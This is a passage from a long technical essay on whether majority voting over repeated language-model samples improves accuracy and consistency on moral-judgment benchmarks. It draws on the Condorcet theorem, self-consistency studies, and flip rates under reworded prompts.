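Under these premises, a majority becomes more likely to be correct as the (odd) number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. The formula for *q* gives this probability when *p* is the probability that a single voter is correct. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of fifteen is right 79% of the time.

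Even if every premise of the theorem holds, it is reasonable to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one. In Sasahara and colleagues' example, fourteen advisers are each right with probability 0.7, and their majority is right about 94% of the time. When the votes split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time.

For moral questions, the controversial premise is the first one, that some fact makes one option correct regardless of who votes or how they deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this premise doesn't require moral realism, the view that moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks. The theorem can also use moral truths that a society constructs, provided it constructed them before the vote. If a dilemma has no correct verdict, voting can still make the model's answers steadier, but not more accurate.

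The independence premise usually fails for people. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar misleads many of them at once, even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, and notes that they usually make voters' errors overlap. Samples from a language model are independent draws once the prompt and the model are fixed, even though they share a prompt and all of their training, and so have more in common than jurors do. The software starts each sample afresh, so someone who already knows *p* can't predict the second verdict any better by learning that the first was "wrong".

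Independence is easy to satisfy here, so the result depends on the second premise, which must hold for the particular question and not just on average over many questions. *Escape Sky-High Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows that, by the law of large numbers, the frequency of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it at the chosen temperature. A large enough vote therefore removes the noise of drawing a single sample and returns the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is incorrect.

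Suppose a dilemma has two possible verdicts and the model gives the correct one in 40% of samples. A majority vote of fifteen samples is then correct only 21% of the time. Voting also raises the chance that two replies agree from 52% to 66%, exactly as it would if the model favoured the correct verdict by the same margin. A developer who measured only repeat agreement would record an improvement.

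In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) use this to explain how voting behaves over a whole benchmark. They assign each question its own probability *p*ᵢ that a single sample is correct. As the number of samples grows, the vote's chance of being correct approaches 1 if *p*ᵢ is above one half and 0 if it is below, more slowly the closer *p*ᵢ is to one half. They then assume the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and average over it. The resulting accuracy curve rises smoothly and levels off below 100%, as they also saw on real benchmarks.

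Suppose the probability that a single sample is correct varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2. A single sample is then correct 60% of the time on average. The correct answer is the more likely one on 69% of questions, so the accuracy of a very large vote approaches 69%. Average accuracy rises by nine points, but accuracy on the other 31% of questions falls towards zero.

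Wang, Jain and colleagues checked both halves of this account with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, on 100 questions from each of several mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. Answers that appeared more often were more likely to be correct, which is why voting helped overall. On questions where the majority answer was incorrect, accuracy fell as they sampled more answers. They also extended the probability model to several options and reached the same conclusion, except that the correct answer no longer needs a probability above one half.

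The theory of human juries has a similar result. If jurors' votes are independent given the shared evidence, and that evidence favours the truth more often than it misleads, a larger jury is more reliable than a smaller one, but only up to a limit. In the theorem described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that limit is the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. For a model, the prompt and whatever the model learned in training take the place of the evidence, and extra sampling doesn't change either of them.

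Some papers attribute the problem to correlated errors instead. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which studies debates between models, states that the guarantee behind majority voting fails when voters' errors are not independent, and cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that votes can then lock in incorrect answers. For repeated samples, this explanation describes the same fact across many questions rather than on a single one. In the beta example, a sample drawn on a random question has a 40% chance of being incorrect. If the first sample is incorrect, the second has a 50% chance of being incorrect too, because the first error suggests that the question is hard for the model. Errors are therefore correlated across many questions, even though the draws on any single question are independent.

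### How often voting backfires

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measures how often a majority vote lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models without built-in reasoning modes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. Compared with a single sample, a vote of 64 lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A prediction fixed in advance, that this would happen on at least a third of questions, held on 151 questions beyond those examined first.

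Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two results are compatible because a question counts as a loss however small the loss is. A question that a model answers correctly in 2% of samples loses two percentage points under voting, but it counts as much as the worst question, which lost 47. The largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. The Qwen result is more informative, because guessing would score about 25% on this test and Llama therefore had little accuracy to lose.

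Agreement among samples helped to predict whether Qwen's most common answer was correct, but not whether Llama's was. On the 59 questions where at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% where agreement was below one half. A developer who trusted the vote when agreement was high would still have accepted a wrong answer on nearly half of those 59 questions. Llama's most common answer was correct on 28.6% of its 35 high-agreement questions and 30.4% of its low-agreement ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

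*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also used agreement to decide how many samples to draw. If at least six of the first eight samples agreed, the program accepted their answer. Otherwise it took the full vote of 64. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always taking the full vote, while the average number of samples fell to about 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama. The rule was unlikely to raise accuracy much, because when six of the first eight samples agree, the full vote will usually return the same answer. To avoid the losses, the program would have had to identify the questions on which the most common answer was wrong, and high agreement doesn't distinguish those from the questions on which it was right.

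The first version of the paper attributed the failure to confidence not tracking correctness. The revised version withdraws that as a general explanation, partly because it would not predict that Llama does worse when its samples agree more, and leaves the failure of agreement unexplained. Most of the losses seem to need no further mechanism, since a model that has learned something false, or that falls for a plausible wrong option, will tend to make the same mistake every time, and GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible.

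The revision adds a test of whether samples that disagreed with the most common answer were less confident, and finds that they were not. On 69 questions held back for this test, the dissenting Qwen samples still typically gave their own answer letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next best letter. The probability of the final letter would therefore have been useless for choosing between the disagreeing samples. This suggests that the samples diverge somewhere in the chain of thought, and that the verdict is settled by the time the model writes the final letter. The finding rests on one small model, and an attempt to repeat it on a second failed because too many replies were cut off.

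A different kind of task shows the same division between questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, check yes or no whether a coding agent's work met each of a list of requirements. On 80.2% of the requirements, a single check was more likely than not to be correct, and voting raised accuracy to close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% follows from the method, because the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the requirements into these two groups. The 10.5% is more informative because it shows that the judge was nearly always wrong on these requirements, rather than split between yes and no, so voting could not correct its errors and had few correct verdicts to overturn.

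Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they repeat many of those they do make. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites work from 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, who gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, each in several versions with the same meaning. The models got about nine in ten right. Of their errors, 60% came on questions where at least 80% of the versions produced a consistent answer, and in more than three-quarters of those cases the incorrect answer was identical in every version. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance. The study varied the wording instead of repeatedly sampling one prompt, but an error that persists across rewordings is unlikely to disappear when the model answers the same prompt again. Tan and colleagues, who reached a similar view in 2025 after studying errors that recur across samples, recommend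 checking answers with something outside the model, because methods that look for disagreement miss these errors.

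## Whether voting makes moral answers more accurate

Researchers measure a model's accuracy on moral questions as the share of its answers that match reference labels, the verdicts someone chose in advance as correct. The most direct evidence on voting comes from Moral Scenarios, a test in MMLU, which is a large collection of multiple-choice exams for language models. Each question describes two unrelated acts and asks whether the narrator does something "clearly morally wrong, according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020".

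In one question, the narrator writes answers while taking a test in one scenario and cuts many children's hair in another. The model can answer that both acts are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The reference label is "neither".

### What a reference label can settle

Checking the model's answers against the labels tests how well it predicts what most Americans would have thought of these acts in 2020. That is a factual question, so it can have a correct answer even if moral questions don't. Accuracy on these labels doesn't tell us whether those standards were right, or how people in another country would judge the same acts.

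Labels are most useful when nearly everyone would agree on the verdict. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of sentences that differ only in whether someone puts shampoo or sugar in a woman's coffee, and people can label both without a moral theory. The haircut question is harder to label, because cutting children's hair is fine for a hairdresser and wrong for someone who does it without permission. Moral Scenarios is meant to contain only clear cases, but some of its scenarios leave out details that a careful reader would want.

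*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which tests how models change position in debates, counts a change as an error when the question concerns a clear moral norm. On moral trade-offs and policy questions, which it treats as having no single correct answer, a change shows only that the model was influenced. Therefore, only questions about clear norms can test whether voting improves accuracy.

It is harder to tell whether matching a Reddit verdict counts as accuracy. Benchmarks often treat the most popular verdict on a post as correct, however narrowly it won. In an example from *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 54% of verdicts find the narrator at fault and 46% do not, but only 39% of the majority's comments express certainty, compared with 90% of the minority's. A benchmark that keeps only the winning verdict would mark "not at fault" as wrong.

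The label also depends on how researchers combine the comments. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates the reasons in Reddit comments into weighted logical statements and searches for the verdict that best satisfies them. Its verdicts differed from the most popular ones 62% of the time, and independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. If a benchmark switched from popular verdicts to verdicts like these, a model's accuracy could change a lot even if its answers stayed the same.

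### A direct test of voting

In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, Xiao Ma and colleagues at Google tested voting on Moral Scenarios. They used Flan-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions and long since replaced. At a temperature of 0.7, they compared the model's first answer to each question with the most common of five answers.

They did this with three kinds of prompt. The first asked for the answer directly, and the second asked for a chain of thought. The third used counterfactual reasoning, in which the model considers how the situation might have been different. Without worked examples, the counterfactual method has five steps:

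1. The model sees the two scenarios without the answer options and writes as many "what if" questions about them as it can. On the haircut question, it asked why the narrator had cut the children's hair and whether they were happy with the result.
2. It answers its own questions. Here it decided that the children had agreed and that the narrator was a hairdresser at a salon.
3. It writes several summaries of whether the narrator did anything wrong, and why.
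4. It chooses the summary that it considers best.
5. It reads the chosen summary alongside the four answer options and picks one.

On the haircut question this led to the correct answer, "neither", because the model invented facts that made the haircut harmless. Ma and colleagues regard such assumptions as reasonable when a scenario leaves something out, and the reference label presumably rests on a similar one. But a model that assumed the children were unwilling could reason just as carefully and get the question wrong.

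Each kind of prompt also had a version with five worked examples. Ma and colleagues took these from the test's practice questions and wrote the reasoning for them. In the chain-of-thought version, the example about asking a stranger for a cigarette follows one line of thought, in which the stranger may hand one over and the two may chat. The counterfactual version also considers what would happen if the narrator did not ask, or asked rudely.

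| Prompt | One answer | Vote of five | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 57.09% | 53.97% | −3.12 |
| Chain of thought, no examples | 53.18% | 50.00% | −3.18 |
| Counterfactual, no examples | 66.15% | 66.26% | +0.11 |
| Direct, five examples | 68.04% | 64.25% | −3.79 |
| Chain of thought, five examples | 75.31% | 78.55% | +3.24 |
| Counterfactual, five examples | 72.74% | 80.45% | +7.71 |

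The paper's text gives 75.31% for chain of thought with five examples, both with and without voting. The 78.55% comes from the results table and fits the differences reported elsewhere in the text, so the repeated 75.31% is probably an error.

Voting lowered accuracy when the model answered directly, with or without examples, and when it used a chain of thought without examples. It produced sizeable gains only when the prompt included worked examples of reasoning. Those examples raised the accuracy of a single chain of thought by 22 percentage points, about seven times as much as voting then added.

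With five examples, counterfactual reasoning was 2.6 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on a single answer, but 1.9 points more accurate after a vote. Imagining alternatives may make the samples' reasoning more varied, so that more of their mistakes differ and cancel out. Ma and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they describe the advantage after voting as small.

Without examples, voting on the counterfactual answers changed the score by about one question. The method already draws five replies at each step and selects among the summaries, so even its "one answer" score benefits from some repeated sampling. If the five final answers all used the same chosen summary, that would also have limited how much they could differ.

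### How much could be chance

The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 895 questions. On a test of that size, a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a fall of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

The two scores aren't independent, though, because they come from the same questions and the single answer presumably counts as one of the five votes. A better test compares the number of answers that voting changed from right to wrong with the number it changed from wrong to right. The fall from 57.09% to 53.97% is a net loss of 28 correct answers. That would be strong evidence of harm if there were 100 such changes in total, but could plausibly be chance if there were 300. Ma and colleagues don't report how many answers changed.

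The largest gain, 7.71 points, is a net gain of 69 questions, which is statistically significant at the 5% level even if voting changed every answer on the test. This is good evidence that voting helped Flan-PaLM with counterfactual examples. The evidence that voting lowered accuracy elsewhere is weaker. The three falls are similar in size, but they all come from one model on one set of questions, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

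### Why the score could fall

Ma and colleagues report that voting hurt. The likely explanation is that more samples make the model's most likely answer more likely to win, so voting helps only on questions where that answer is already correct. This is an inference, because Ma and colleagues do not publish the vote counts that would show on which questions voting hurt.

A simple example produces a fall of about the right size. Suppose the model answers correctly 95% of the time on half of the questions. On the other half, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. A single answer is then correct 57.5% of the time. A vote of five answers gets nearly all of the first half right but only 6% of the second half, which lowers overall accuracy to about 53%. Voting can therefore make a model less accurate even if it is right more often than not.

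Average accuracy therefore can't predict whether voting will help. Voting made Flan-PaLM less accurate with direct answers and five examples, where it had scored 68%, but much more accurate with counterfactual examples, where it had scored 73%. The difference may depend on how many of the mistakes recurred from sample to sample.

Voting could not have produced the correct answer to the haircut question, which was that neither action was wrong, because none of Flan-PaLM's five samples chose it. When the model used a chain of thought without examples, three samples answered that only the haircut was wrong, and two answered that only writing answers on the test was wrong. Voting on each scenario separately would not have helped, because a majority of three to two would still have judged the haircut wrong.

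The reasoning in one of those samples was better than its verdict. The model wrote that there was nothing wrong with taking a test and that cutting children's hair was only a job, but then chose the option that condemned the test-taking. Majority voting discards the reasoning, so this sample counted as a vote for an answer that its own reasoning contradicted. Worked examples show the model how to choose the option that matches its conclusion, which may be part of why voting began to help once the prompt contained them. One published example can't show how common this mismatch was.

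### Changing what the model considers

If most samples contain the same mistake, a developer has to change how the model reasons instead of drawing more samples. *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram et al., 2024) does this by making the model consider everyone an act affects. The model first lists the people involved, then examines the narrator's motives and the possible consequences. It imagines itself as each person in turn and judges how much the act helps or harms them. It then considers and summarises the best and worst outcomes, decides whether the act was right for everyone, and picks an answer. The procedure takes ten turns with the model.

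They tested it on 400 questions from Moral Scenarios, using models that are also out of date. GPT-4 scored 78% when answering directly, 80% with a chain of thought and 86% with the new method. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 42%, 52% and 71%. In a separate table, which adds the steps one at a time, GPT-4 scored 83% with every step included. With every step except the final moral evaluation, it scored 80%, the same as with an ordinary chain of thought.

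The counterfactual method that had helped Flan-PaLM reduced GPT-4's score to 60%. One published example suggests why. In one scenario the narrator claims to have a stomach ache because they feel like leaving work early, and in the other they lock their parents' gun safe while the parents sleep. Under the counterfactual method, the model considered whether the narrator might have had a real medical emergency, which the scenario had already ruled out, and concluded that neither act was clearly wrong. Under *Skin-in-the-Game*'s procedure, it judged the lie wrong and locking the safe acceptable, which is almost certainly the reference answer. Inventing charitable details had produced the right answer in the haircut example, but it probably produced the wrong one here.

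Human annotators attributed 31% of the new method's errors on Moral Scenarios to exaggerated expectations of harm and 28% to unsupported assumptions. In one case, a veteran who had lost both legs parked in a disabled space, and the model generated the objection that someone who genuinely needed the space might lose it.

Sel and colleagues did not compare their method with voting. They mention voting as an approach that theirs could complement, and ran their accuracy tests at temperature 0. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computing, perhaps ten chains of thought for the vote against one ten-turn run. Without it, it is unclear how much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 19-point gain over a chain of thought came from considering other people and how much from using the model more. Asking all the questions in a single prompt scored only 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing,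 so the separate turns clearly mattered. But a score that low may also mean that the combined prompt caused a problem unrelated to moral reasoning.

### Tests on newer models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured whether voting over repeated samples raises accuracy on a labelled moral test, so this may be untested on current models.

*ProMoral-Bench* comes closest to testing this. Thomas and colleagues compared ten kinds of prompt on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all released in 2025 and since replaced. They ran each prompt once per question at temperature 0, so there were no repeated answers to vote on. But their results show how much room there is for voting to improve accuracy.

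On ETHICS, a benchmark of short and mostly clear-cut moral questions, the best prompt for each model scored between 92% and 96%. On Scruples, which uses Reddit dilemmas with five possible verdicts, the best scores were between 59% and 66%. These lower scores leave more room for voting to improve accuracy, but the Scruples labels are also more open to dispute.

| Model | ETHICS, direct | ETHICS, counterfactual | Scruples, chain of thought | Scruples, chain of thought with examples |
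|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 72.4% | 31.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 48.8% | 53.0% |

The counterfactual method scored lower than asking directly for all four models on ETHICS, although it used at least about 13,000 tokens per question. Thomas and colleagues tested it on only 50 to 100 questions per model because of the cost, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. They also used only one version of the prompt, and a better one might do well. Even so, there is little evidence that Flan-PaLM's gain from this method carries over to newer models.

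Adding worked examples to a chain of thought raised every model's Scruples score. Thomas and colleagues warn that their examples came from the same datasets as the test questions. Such examples can teach a model how a particular benchmark assigns labels, as well as how to reason about the cases. The same caution applies to the 22-point gain in the Flan-PaLM test, whose examples also came from the benchmark.

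Two other studies used repeated or combined answers for different purposes. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) collected five chains of thought from each of 20 models on 1,357 combinations of country and moral topic, and measured how similar each model's repeated judgments were. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combined ratings of Reddit dilemmas from several different models, so its results can't show the effect of voting among several answers from one model.

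Outside morality, there is some evidence that voting can bring a model's grades closer to human ones. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models graded text three times, with human judgments as the reference. The majority grade was more accurate than the average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than the best single run. Turning off random sampling reduced accuracy.

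Voting could not raise or lower the accuracy of the steadiest models by much. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1's verdict varied across three runs on 3.9% of the Reddit dilemmas. When three runs split two to one, a run picked at random agrees with the majority two-thirds of the time. A vote of three could therefore change GPT-4.1's accuracy by at most about 1.3 percentage points, a third of 3.9. For DeepSeek V3, which varied on 13.4% of the dilemmas, the limit is about 4.5 points. These limits ignore the few dilemmas that produced three different verdicts, and a very large vote could shift accuracy by about twice as much. Flan-PaLM could gain 7.71 points because its answers varied far more.

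The missing test would be easy to run. Researchers could draw 15 chains of thought per question from a current model on a labelled moral test, and publish every verdict next to its label. Averaging accuracy over all 15 would give a less noisy estimate of single-sample accuracy than using only the first. Anyone could use the same data to calculate the accuracy of votes over fewer samples, and check whether the losses fall on questions where the most common answer is wrong. The test should also include a prompt with worked examples, since these improved Flan-PaLM's answers far more than voting did.

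## Agreement on one wording and stability across wordings

Two people who describe the same quarrel to a chatbot will rarely use the same words. Repeat agreement doesn't measure whether they will get the same verdict, because it comes from rerunning an identical prompt. A model can be almost perfectly consistent on each person's wording and still give them opposite verdicts. The usual measure of stability across wordings is the flip rate, the share of cases in which changing the prompt changes the verdict.

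### Which changes should move a verdict

When a model changes its judgment after a dilemma is altered, that is a fault only if the alteration was morally irrelevant. Option labels are the clearest example. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, which carries the Royal Society's news release on Oh and Demberg's work, reports that renaming the options from "Case 1" to "(A)" could change a model's choice in their dilemmas about self-driving cars. No moral theory gives weight to an option's label. The order of the options shouldn't matter either, nor should the weather on the day of a quarrel.

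Facts about consequences and relationships are different. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) took 302 high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, a survey by Scherrer and colleagues, and used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages who can only be saved by killing the gang's leader. The first kind of variation spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, the second describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages become "your family".

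Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who took a survey on 20 of the scenarios. The people responded most to relationships (12.2 points) and least to spelled-out consequences (8.3 points), whereas most of the models responded most to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer did not include a control that changed the wording without changing anything relevant, so rewording alone may explain part of the shift. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since nearly every model moved in the same direction.

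People disagree about how much some of these changes should matter. A utilitarian who weighs everyone equally would give the decision-maker's family no extra weight, while many people think family ties create special duties. A vivid description of suffering may add no new facts. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable and describe three positions: a model could decline to judge dilemmas, keep strictly to rules, or weigh circumstances roughly as people do. A developer has to decide which changes should affect a judgment, and how much, before counting flips as errors.

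Changing the narrator is another disputed case. A story told in the first person is one party's version, and a careful reader may discount it. Rewriting it in a neutral third person removes that reason for doubt, even if every event stays the same.

### Flip rates on Reddit dilemmas

The largest set of flip rates for everyday moral questions comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven altered versions of each of their 2,939 Reddit dilemmas, and the four models judged each version once. The reference was the most common verdict from three runs on the original story. There were three families of alterations:

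- Surface edits removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Point-of-view changes removed the language of the Reddit forum and retold the story in either the first or the third person.
- Persuasion cues added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

They also changed the instructions on a smaller sample of stories. The table shows the results beside the two measures of repeat agreement: the normalised entropy of 15 samples on 200 dilemmas, and the share of all dilemmas on which three identical runs differed.

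| Model | Entropy | Identical runs differ | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.093 | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
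| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| All four | | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for surface edits as noise, because identical runs differed on 4% to 13% of dilemmas. This comparison overstates the noise, because the 4% to 13% counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip is one new run that differs from an established verdict. With two possible verdicts, one more run of the same prompt would differ from the majority of three between a third and two-thirds as often as three runs disagree. The expected noise is therefore about 3% to 5.5% on average, and only 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts flipped on 7.3% of surface edits. On these figures, small edits have a modest effect beyond noise.

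Some of the surface edits may also have been relevant to the verdict. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. But at least three models also changed their verdict in a case where the only edit was a sentence saying that the weather had been unusually warm.

The 24.3% for point of view is well above any estimate of the noise, and 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdict under surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. However, the labels changed along with the narrator. The original stories came with Reddit's own labels and a question about whether the poster was "the asshole". The first-person versions used labels such as "At_Fault", and the third-person versions used a third set.

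The first-person versions help separate these causes because they kept the original narrator. One published example changes little more than the opening question, from the Reddit abbreviation to "Am I at fault". These versions still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. Most of the effect may therefore come from the forum's vocabulary and the labels, with the switch from "I" to "the main person" adding about six points. Reddit training data includes many posts in the forum's format, each followed by replies that mostly side with the poster, so the format itself could plausibly affect a model's verdict.

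Persuasion cues did not always work as intended. When Gemini replaced the tea story's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from "no one at fault" to blaming the narrator. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic". Across all the dilemmas, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and reporting that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3. A reader could defend either shift, since other people's opinions are weak evidence about what happened, and a lack of self-doubt may be weak evidence about the narrator.

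Verdicts that no one or everyone was at fault flipped most often, and verdicts against the other party flipped least. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the flip rate for "no one at fault" as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another. Of all flips under altered stories, 58.0% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which is probably what the person asking most wants to know.

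### Changing the instructions

Changing the instructions leaves the story the same, so a changed verdict is harder to defend. The default instructions put the verdict before the explanation. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, a separate text in which developers tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5%. The moved instructions were also slightly shorter, so their position may not explain all of these changes.

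GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts more reliably than the other three models, but it changed 39% of them when the position of the instructions changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. With 100 stories per model, each figure has a margin of error of six to ten percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap. A developer who chose between these two models on repeat agreement alone would have picked GPT-4.1, whose verdicts depended more on where the instructions were.

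These rates are probably higher than they would be on typical posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the stories so that each of four verdicts made up a quarter of the sample, whereas 55.6% of verdicts on the full set blamed the other party. That verdict is the most stable, and it makes up a smaller share of the balanced sample.

The 55% for free advice needs even more caution, because another model sorted the replies into verdicts. On 59 replies that two people also sorted, that model agreed with one of them 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, so many of the apparent flips could be sorting errors. The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Among the flips that changed the answer to that question, 775 cleared a narrator whom the structured prompt had blamed, and 100 went the other way.

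Longer reasoning did not remove the problem. On the same kind of sample, four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) had an overall flip rate of 19.4%. This was not far below the 22% to 28% that ordinary models showed between pairs of structured prompts. The fairest comparisons are between two versions of one model. Extended thinking raised the share of cases in which Claude gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts from 67.8% to 69.2%. The share was 61.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4% compared with 58.9%), but the two differ in more than reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and their flip rates may be lower.

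Verdicts were less stable when the models re-examined their conclusions in their reasoning. The verdict stayed the same in 37.9% of cases where they did so under all three prompts, compared with 76.2% of cases where they never did. The rechecking is probably a sign that the dilemma is hard, not a cause of the instability.

### How well agreement predicts flips

Low agreement among samples identifies the dilemmas that flip to some extent, so a developer could use the vote share as a limited warning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 14 of the 15 runs and counted flips against the verdict of the remaining one, so that the same run could not influence both numbers. The correlation between entropy and flip rate was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. The abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71 without explaining the discrepancy. The lower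 figures are safer to use because the paper describes how they were obtained.

Entropy accounts for about 5% of the variation in flip rates between dilemmas at a correlation of 0.23, and about 24% at 0.49. When the samples are badly divided, with an entropy of 0.4, the fitted curves predict that 35% to 55% of altered versions will flip. When the samples are nearly unanimous, with an entropy of 0.05, the curves still predict 15% to 25%. A split vote is therefore a useful warning that the verdict may depend on the wording, but a near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that another wording would give the same verdict.

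None of these repeat figures strictly describe chain-of-thought samples, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. Samples that reason first might disagree more often. The 22.8% flip rate for explanation-first prompts doesn't show whether they do, because it measures changes between two prompts, not between repeated runs of the same prompt.

### Two confident votes for opposite verdicts

Suppose a boyfriend and a girlfriend each ask a model whether he was wrong to question her about the tea. They agree on the facts but word the question differently. On his wording the model answers "not wrong" in 90% of samples, and on hers it answers "wrong" in 90%. If each gets a single sample, they receive the same verdict when exactly one sample is the minority answer for its wording, which happens 18% of the time.

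The developer then samples five answers and takes a vote. For each wording, the vote returns the usual verdict 99% of the time, and the winning verdict gets about 90% of the votes on average.

| | One sample each | Vote of five each |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with the same wording agree | 82% | 98% |
| Two people with different wordings agree | 18% | 2% |
| Two people with random wordings agree | 50% | 50% |

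Voting has removed the random variation that sometimes gave the couple the same answer. If half of all users choose each wording, the overall chance that two users agree stays at exactly 50%, no matter how many samples go into each vote. The developer would still see a large improvement in tests that repeated one wording.

Voting increases agreement between two wordings when the model's most likely verdict is the same for both. If the model answers "wrong" in 60% of samples on one wording and 90% on the other, two single samples, one from each wording, agree 58% of the time, and two votes of five agree 68% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the most likely verdict changes with the wording, because a large vote returns the most likely verdict for each prompt, which removes differences between runs but not the bias of the wording.

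An older experiment that varied the temperature found a similar separation. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 moral questions, had a model write five paraphrases of each, and measured how similar in meaning eleven models' answers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest at 0.681, followed by GPT-4 at 0.641. These scores measure the similarity of free text, not the share of matching verdicts, and all the models are now obsolete.

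For 500 of the questions, Bonagiri and colleagues compared five answers to the same wording with one answer to each of five paraphrases. Raising the temperature made the answers to the same wording less alike, but it hardly changed how similar the answers to different paraphrases were. They concluded that changing how a model samples will not make it consistent. They didn't test voting, which combines several samples rather than only adjusting their randomness, but their result is what one would expect if most of the disagreement between paraphrases comes from the wording.

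### Spreading the samples over wordings

The obvious remedy is to spread the samples across several wordings. In the tea example, the developer could draw five samples on each wording and count all ten together. The vote would tie 46% of the time, and otherwise the two verdicts would be equally likely to win. Pooling does not produce a stable verdict, but the developer can see this from the close vote. Separate counts would show that the model's answers were nearly unanimous on each wording, but for opposite verdicts.

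Spreading also gives a better estimate when the wordings differ less drastically. Let *p̄* be the average true share of a verdict over all the wordings that users might choose, and let *τ* be the standard deviation of that share from one wording to another. If the developer picks *W* wordings at random and draws *r* samples on each, the variance of the pooled vote share is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{W} + \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \tau^2}{Wr}$$

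The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from the randomness of the samples. More samples on the same wordings shrink only the second term.

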